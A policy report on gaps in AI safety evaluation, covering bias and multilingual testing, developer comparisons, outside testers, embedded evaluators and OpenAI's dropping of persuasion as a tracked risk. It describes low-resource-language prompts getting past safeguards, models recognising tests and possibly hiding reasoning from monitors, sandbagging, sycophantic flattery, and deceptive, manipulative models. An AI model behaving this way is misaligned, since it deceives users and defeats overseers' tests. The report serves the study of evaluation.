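Reuel and colleagues found their ten interviewees through professional contacts. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society group, and most were in the United States. Their accounts can explain how such decisions come about, but the sample is too small to show how common a motive is.

Several people said that good methods don't exist. One university researcher thought bias depended so heavily on context that there were no evaluations for it. A company evaluator said that designing new evaluations took an enormous amount of time. This explanation is convincing for labour conditions, where the study found no outside evaluations, and fairly convincing for privacy. It is weaker for bias, since the dataset contains 465 outside evaluations of it, and barely convincing for environmental impact, which developers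 used to report and then stopped reporting.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of the complaint about methods in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. They examined 22 common fairness measures and found that most describe how severe an unfair result is. Few follow good practice in showing how uncertain that estimate is, or how uncertain it is that the harm will occur. Suppose a test finds that a model ranks equally qualified women slightly below men when it sorts job applications. An employer would want to know how often this would happen in its own hiring and how far to trust the measured gap. Without that information, a release team may not know how to act on the result.

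Reputation also affects the choice. According to the same university researcher, companies concentrate on toxic output because it fits the way they already manage corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. A screenshot of a chatbot using a slur can make the news the same day, but when thousands of job applicants are each put at a small disadvantage, none of them can see it. The researcher's account is consistent with the scores, in which sensitive content comes first. An employee at another company said that firms stay silent about the environment because they don't want to look bad.

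One interviewee who works on model design at an American company said that bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". This is one person's account, and politics in 2025 can't explain all of the fall in bias scores, which began in 2023.

The same person said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. This reason explains more than any other given in the interviews. It accounts for the decline in environmental reporting, which no customer or law demanded from most developers. It also suggests that better methods alone would not bring back the missing tests.

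### An earlier review of the tests themselves

Reuel and colleagues studied what developers publish. An earlier paper from Google DeepMind, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), surveyed the tests available to developers. The team sorted more than 200 safety evaluations by the harm each addressed, the kind of output it tested and how much of the surrounding situation it took into account, and found three gaps.

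Few evaluations covered anything other than text, even though models were starting to produce images, sound and video. Several ethical and social risks had no evaluations. Most tests examined the model by itself, without the people using it or the institutions around it. Such tests miss problems like the one found in the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people using a medical chatbot did far worse than the chatbot did alone.

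An earlier version of the review, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), cautions that having many evaluations for a harm does not prove that they cover it well, but having none means that nobody can currently evaluate it. The review is two years old and the list of tests has grown, so its totals are out of date. The third gap has persisted most clearly, since Anthropic's bias test for Fable 5 still involved no real users.

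*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) gives a rough indication of how models may perform on dimensions that developers don't report. The 20 commercial models averaged 95.7% on misinformation, a familiar subject for testers, but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for the company that sells the testing tool, the tool itself wrote the 25 deliberately difficult prompts for each subject, and an AI model scored the responses. The privacy policy in the test also covered writing text in a real person's name, which is different from leaking training data. The exact scores deserve little weight, but a gap that large is a reason not to assume that models behave well where developers publish nothing.

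### Harms that English-language tests miss

A developer can test for every harm on its list and still overlook people it did not consider when writing the list. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Later work found that prompts in such languages produced harmful content about three times as often as prompts in well-resourced languages, even when nobody was attacking the model. Someone who asks an ordinary question in one of these languages may therefore get less protection than an English speaker.

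Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small test of whether the problem persists, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model received 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 translated requests (9.3%), including at least one in each language.

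The evidence is modest. Another AI model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The statistical test treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.0013 suggests. Llama 3.1 is also well behind the models that leading developers now release. Gaikwad presents the experiment only as proof that the gap can exist, and as a check that anyone can repeat on a laptop in about two hours.

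*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 Indic languages, which more than 1.2 billion people speak. Identical prompts received the same safety judgement across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models let unsafe material through, while others refused harmless requests or treated ordinary political topics as dangerous. A developer that counted only harmful answers would miss this overcaution, which makes the product less useful to speakers of the affected languages.

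Translating the English tests is only a partial remedy, because slang, euphemisms and religious or political references often disappear in translation, and they may be what makes a message threatening. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared how models internally represent harmful prompts in different languages. Within a language, the representations were very similar whether the prompts were literal translations or rewritten for the local culture, but both kinds had only a weak connection to the patterns associated with safety in English. This finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers, but it offers a plausible reason why safety training in English carries over poorly.

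Some harms are missing from the list in every language. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the product, and compares it to a failure with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a finger. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The devices worked well for that group but missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. More careful testing on people with light skin would not have revealed this.

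Automated red teaming has the same limit. It searches a given list of harms faster and more cheaply than people can, but it rarely finds harms that are missing from the list. For example, Anthropic's seven-language misuse test of Fable 5 followed the company's usage policy, so a local form of incitement that the policy's writers had never encountered could go untested in all seven languages.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers correct such problems after release, as reports come in, and suggests this may be why the 9.3% is so far below the 79% of 2023, though the two figures come from different models and prompts. But the databases that collect AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to learn of harm to people whom those outlets seldom cover. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind's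 account of its own methods, acknowledged that the field needed more tests in other languages and cultures. Gaikwad would go further and require every benchmark to list the languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out, with regular funding for evaluators who live in them.

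## Nine companies compared on tests for catastrophic risk

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine leading developers and found that the documents of four gave no details of any tests for dangers involving weapons, hacking or models that act on their own. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on these dangers, so one would expect developers to test for them even if they neglect bias or privacy, and the largest American companies mostly do.

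### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the July 2026 edition of the Index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They relied mainly on system cards and other public documents up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The experts decided how much each indicator should count, and the Institute averaged their grades.

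Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. In risk assessment, the domain that covers testing, the top three each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. A C in this domain means partial assessments, uneven methods and little outside input.

The Institute has a stake in the debate. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that tests thoroughly but opposes a ban could lose credit. The Institute also chose the panel, which includes the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The grades therefore deserve less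 weight than the grading sheets behind them, which list what each company published, usually with page numbers that readers can check.

### What each company tested

The sheets cover each company's flagship model. In the table below, "none" means that the Future of Life Institute found no published test.

| Company and model | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking | AI research ability | Loss of control | Manipulation |
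|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Probing by two experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two simulated campaigns |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Biochemistry questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Expert-written questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study with human participants |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Assessed with biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
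| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Knowledge questions | Two benchmarks | None | Deception and flattery only | Same tests as for loss of control |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | No details | General benchmark only | None | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None | None | None | None |

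Companies with a "yes" for the same test may have done very different amounts of work. For hacking, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated computer networks from start to finish, and three outside organisations ran further tests, while xAI reported results from two public benchmarks. Almost all the companies give chemistry less attention than biology. Anthropic's expert red team for Opus 4.7 had nine biologists and two chemists. OpenAI says it puts biology first because a biological attack could do more harm.

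xAI's missing tests of AI research ability are the most conspicuous gap among the five companies that published results. A model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors and leave less time to test them. OpenAI looked for this ability by giving GPT-5.5 20 problems that had each held up its own staff for at least a day. Google DeepMind used a set of seven research tasks but left out two because they needed internet access. One reviewer said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes".

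Companies test for manipulation the least consistently. In a Google DeepMind study, the odds that people changed their beliefs after talking to the model were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. The company judged this to be below its alert threshold. OpenAI, which stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2025, published no test. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could trick people into giving up access to computer systems, but counted this as a hacking test.

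Companies with blanks at the bottom of the table may have run tests and kept the results private, as with bias. China has no binding national rules on how to assess these risks, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may look to government standards, whereas American ones publish voluntary commitments. That can't explain the blanks for Mistral, which is French. The Index also isn't entirely consistent, since it praises Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency towards misalignment but lists no test of it. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

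Companies can fill such gaps quickly. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta's entry for Llama 4 had few details on weapons and hacking and nothing on AI research or loss of control. Meta's next flagship had tests for all four. xAI tested Grok 4's persuasion with a game in which the model tries to make another player say a secret word, but the entry for Grok 4.1 has no such test.

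Some of the Institute's own reviewers thought the list of dangers was too short. One criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any explanation of how companies choose which risks to test.

### From a test result to a decision

A test affects a release only if the company has decided what to do about the result. In a well-made framework, that decision is an if-then rule, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version. The company first states its risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then sets a danger threshold and pairs it with a protection threshold. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the protection threshold, and if it can't, it must pause development or release.

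A company might decide, for example, that once a model solves virology problems as well as the average specialist, its filters must withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. Meta roughly followed this pattern with Muse Spark. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model "high risk". It then added safeguards, lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

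Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are harsh for a field only a few years old, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science can't explain all of the shortfall.

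All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model has exceeded the limit. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed. Seven gave internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

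The study scored what companies had written down, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. The study's agreement with the Index is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence.

The "then" part of the rule has since become weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But if every company waits for the others, a model may be released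 despite a test result that should have stopped it.

### Who pays the outside testers

Independent testing could offset some of this discretion, but there is little of it. Developers ran about two thirds of the evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced, which leaves just over two outside evaluations per system card. The same small group of charities, companies and governments provides most of the outside evaluators' funding.

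Developers also pay some testers directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute which testers had no financial ties to it and which did not depend on its business. Both lists included METR and the American and British government institutes, but neither included Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, which all tested GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. It says it checks their independence and that, as at OpenAI, payment doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic and Meta gave no details.

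A payment that doesn't depend on the result can still influence a tester who wants to be hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, because charitable money is too small and unpredictable. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may still pay for the audit.

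Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the problem goes beyond contracts. The essay examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation and research organisations, and traces many of its members' funds and staff to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people in the movement prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe. Some of its wealthy donors also invest in AI companies, and people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of one organisation in the forum, for example, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity linked to the movement.

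Bak-Coleman does not show that any funder changed a result, and says the argument is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. Bak-Coleman proposes a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would, just as they would trust oil rig inspections less if investors in oil companies funded the inspectors. The ties may also affect which risks get tested, because donors who fear extinction have more reason to pay for tests of loss of control than for tests of bias.

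The AI Evaluator Forum's own rules don't fully meet this objection. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. The letter also asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but it does not specifically rule out money from a donor who holds shares in the company under test.

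Control over publication matters as much as money. After one evaluation for OpenAI, METR wrote that the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust oversight.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of the safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models, but METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's broader risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta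 and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. Such reviews examine a company's general case for safety but do not check most of the individual test results in a system card.

### How long outside testers get

Developers often don't say how much time they give outside testers. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published figures that miclchen collected with the help of an AI model and spot-checked. The list quotes system cards and METR's reports for each figure.

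| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

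The list is incomplete and, because it was compiled with AI assistance, may contain errors, but the companies' own answers are consistent with it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. METR may have had close to that with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release.

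A few days may be enough to run an existing test on a model similar to the last one, but not to design a new test for unfamiliar behaviour. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before its release. According to miclchen, Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule.

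Realistic tests are also expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a proper hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

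### How much a good result proves

A developer can list a risk and still test for it poorly. The quality of a test depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance by giving it tools, more time to think or several attempts. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. The top four companies in the Index each described several elicitation techniques. Meta, for instance, allowed up to 30 attempts at some hacking challenges. xAI mentioned only that it had removed the model's safeguards, and the other four companies described no techniques.

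A model doesn't always show its most dangerous abilities when given more time to reason. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly worse at hacking with its "Deep Think" mode, which reasons for longer, than without it. A developer that tested only the mode it expected to be strongest would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

Some tests have become too easy to be useful. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that recent models had almost exhausted tests of this type. Such a score establishes a minimum level of ability but not its upper limit. Controlled trials with people would give better evidence about misuse, yet the Future of Life Institute found none for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run two for the previous Opus model and ran small ones again for Claude Fable 5, which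 the Index did not grade.

A company can test for a risk without setting a threshold for the results. xAI found that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor but assigned the model no risk level, so xAI did not have to take any particular action. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers, based partly on staff members' impressions of working with the model. That judgement may well be right, but another company could have reached a different one from the same evidence.

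Critics of this approach think companies should have to show that their systems are safe. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators instead let companies carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute itself has said that the science is too young for evaluations to certify a model as safe, though it considers them useful for checking companies' claims.

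Anthropic and Meta both added protections against biological weapons misuse without proof of danger, because they could not rule it out. This makes the safeguards more important, and several companies pay outsiders to attack them. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal method of defeating its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5.5's biology protections. xAI's reward programme covers only conventional security flaws, not the behaviour of its models.

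Tests for loss of control are also less reliable if the model recognises them, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to when Apollo tested it. Testers look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model that could control what it writes there could hide those signs. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for this ability and treats it as an early warning sign. The review panel also questioned whether written reasoning shows how a model reaches its answers.

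OpenAI has also tried to make its tests look more like ordinary use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how the company replays earlier conversations, with private details protected, and has the new model write the replies. OpenAI reports that models are less likely to recognise this as a test, and that the method gave better estimates of how often they would misbehave after release. The method should work best for fairly common faults, because a sample of past conversations is unlikely to include the rare situations in which a model could do catastrophic damage.

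### Letting evaluators inside

Many evaluators think that testing a finished model from outside can't answer the most important questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do serious damage inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Most outside evaluators have never seen those internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff were using the model widely before outsiders had finished their tests. Meta said that its outside tests were finished before its staff used the model widely.

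In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions, and says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

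OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first partners. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect such attempts from the models' reasoning.

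OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it can also delay bad news until after a launch.

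Apollo negotiated the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against their users.

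## OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks that could delay a model's release. It published its reasons and its criteria for choosing risks, so outsiders can compare the two. The Future of Life Institute found no published manipulation test for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had run such tests on earlier models.

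### How OpenAI tested persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework for risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people (OpenAI, 2023). It tracked four such risks: hacking, CBRN weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence.

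OpenAI rated each risk "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". It could release a model only if every rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. A "high" rating for persuasion would therefore have blocked a release, just as a "high" rating for biological weapons would have.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, describes how the company rated the model's persuasion risk. For text, OpenAI measured how much the model's articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with professional writers' articles. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writers in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect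 of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips.

OpenAI rated the voice results "low" and the text results just inside "medium". It rated the other three categories "low", so GPT-4o's overall rating of "medium" was due to persuasion alone.

For its system card on o1, released that December, OpenAI used a different test. It took posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, had models write replies, and asked human graders to rate them alongside real replies. A reply from one of the leading models had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI kept the rating at "medium" because it saw no clearly superhuman performance. But the typical Reddit user is much less persuasive than a professional writer, so comparing the two tests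 doesn't show how much the models had improved.

### The revision of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that it handles smaller harms elsewhere. The 2023 definition was similar, and persuasion was then on the list of tracked risks. The main change was that a risk must now meet five criteria before OpenAI will track it. Tracking a risk means testing every major new model for it and preparing safeguards.

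Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company dropped the "low" and "medium" levels.

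OpenAI also created a second list, "Research Categories", for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promised to study these and develop better tests for them. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there from its tracked categories because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The other four categories are acting for long periods without human direction, self-replication, deliberately doing badly on tests ("sandbagging"), and undermining safeguards.

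OpenAI put persuasion on neither list. It now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which forbids using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates customers who run influence operations. It supports technical standards and state laws for labelling the origin of AI-generated media. Most of this work takes place after a model is released, and none of it includes a test result that would delay a release.

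### Persuasion and cyberattack under the five criteria

OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks do not meet its definition of severe harm or "fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say whether persuasion meets each criterion. The table applies the criteria to a large cyberattack and to a mass persuasion campaign.

| Criterion | Cyberattack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the model to severe harm | Met. A model finds unknown flaws in power grid software, and an attacker uses them to cut off the supply. | Arguable. A government uses chatbots to stir up violence or swing an election, but any deaths depend on what many other people then do. |
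| **Measurable:** tests closely track the potential for that harm | Largely met. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a realistic simulated network. | Partly met. Trials measure changes of opinion well, but nobody knows how large a change would lead to thousands of deaths. |
| **Severe:** thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Met in the worst cases, such as long failures of essential services. | Usually not met. A manipulated election may do enormous harm without a death toll or a price. |
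| **Net new:** impossible with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that cost or by that kind of attacker | Met if the model does work that used to need a skilled team. | Probably met. Propaganda is old, but cheap individual conversations with millions of people are new. |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent or repair it | Met. The damage may be done before anyone can repair the software. | Usually not met. Opinions change slowly, and opponents can answer back, though few countries rerun an election. |

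Cyberattack passes fairly comfortably. Persuasion fails mainly on severity, and also has trouble with the last criterion.

AI self-improvement fits the same test poorly, because faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly. OpenAI tracks it because a rapid, hard-to-follow increase in abilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The path from faster research to those consequences has at least as many uncertain steps as the path from mass manipulation to political violence. The criteria therefore leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion over how indirect a harm can be and still qualify.

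### The argument for the change

OpenAI's best argument is that a model's persuasive ability does not reliably predict the damage it will do. An influence operation also needs convincing accounts, an audience and a way to reach it. A company that monitors its service can see thousands of accounts pushing the same message, which testing the model before release could not have shown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements, says that monitoring after release and similar measures may be the best way to deal with these risks.

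Safeguards are also harder to design. A filter can block detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus while barely affecting most users. But the skill that helps a propagandist also helps a doctor persuade a patient to take medicine, or a charity raise money. If a model argued extremely well in a test, it would be unclear what OpenAI should remove. An AI researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is vaguer than a weapon's and hard to evaluate before release.

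A short list of tracked categories also has practical value. Specialists spend time on each one before every major release, and a threshold that nobody can connect to a disaster might delay harmless models or lead staff to take all the thresholds less seriously.

### The objections

Fortune also quoted critics of the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because of how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

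Radsch objects partly to the definition of severe harm. If only deaths, injuries and financial losses count, then damage to a country's democracy barely counts, however great it is. OpenAI can reply that its framework was never meant to cover every serious harm, but a harm handled outside the framework loses the protection of having test results affect a release.

OpenAI may also judge persuasion too leniently under the fifth criterion. Software owners who find a break-in want to repair the damage, but people won over by a campaign may see nothing to repair, and if they include voters or officials, they may resist efforts to undo its effects. This is speculative, and the effects that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o's voice faded within a week. But the framework exists partly to prepare for abilities that models don't have yet.

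OpenAI also can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers, which has been possible with its gpt-oss models since August 2025. Rules for customers do little about a model that influences people when nobody has asked it to, for instance by flattering them and agreeing with whatever they believe. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model behave this way.

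The objection OpenAI has answered least well is that it could have put persuasion on its second list, as a Research Category. It did this with nuclear weapons, which also failed the criteria, and promised to develop better tests for them. Its published reasons explain why persuasion should not be able to block a release, but not why it should also be left off the list of risks that need more research.

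### Two experiments from 2026

Newer evidence bears on whether testing a model's persuasiveness would give its developer useful information. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because many persuasion studies only ask people what they think, and people may change their survey answers without changing their behaviour.

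The comparison group was also much stronger than in OpenAI's earlier tests. In 2024, GPT-4o roughly matched professional writers, and OpenAI rated it "medium" partly for that reason. A developer still using the old scale would have to consider a higher rating for a system that beats experts. Developers can also repeat a test like this for each new model, which could give early warning of a sudden jump in ability.

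Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a different danger in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

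This result is reassuring about one common fear, that a company or government could quietly shift people's political views through an assistant they use every day. Still, if a third of voters used such an assistant and their views shifted by 1 point, the total would move by about a third of a point, which could decide a very close vote. But the experiment covered only one economic policy, and a change in someone's opinion of a policy may not change their vote. People may also be easier to influence on a subject they know nothing about, or harder to influence on one that is part of their identity.

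For pre-release testing, the gap between 1 and 21 matters more than either figure. A developer that tested only open conversations could greatly overestimate the danger of covert influence. One that tested only covert influence could conclude that its model was harmless, although a campaign that got people to argue with it might be very effective. The covert test also took eight weeks, far longer than outside testers usually get before a release. Developers could run it on an earlier model and use a shorter test to check whether the new model was much more persuasive.

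Together, the experiments support OpenAI's view that a single persuasion score can't predict harm to society, but they don't justify having no test at all. AI is now better than skilled people at open persuasion, and a developer could measure this ability before release without treating every high score as a catastrophic risk.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic do

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to add to harm on a severe scale.

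The 3.6-fold increase in the odds of belief change in its study of Gemini 3.1 Pro may sound larger than it is, because odds are the ratio of people who changed their minds to people who didn't. If 20% of a comparison group changed their minds, odds 3.6 times as high would mean about 47% in the other group. That is still a big difference, though 3.6 was the highest figure, not the average, and the company judged it to be below its alert threshold. A company can therefore keep manipulation on its list, find a strong effect and still release the model, but it has to publish a judgement that others can question.

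Anthropic was slower to include the risk. In the October 2024 version of its policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to make a commitment. By the time it released Claude Fable 5, it had written thresholds for large-scale manipulation, based on how much of a deceptive campaign a model can run without human help.

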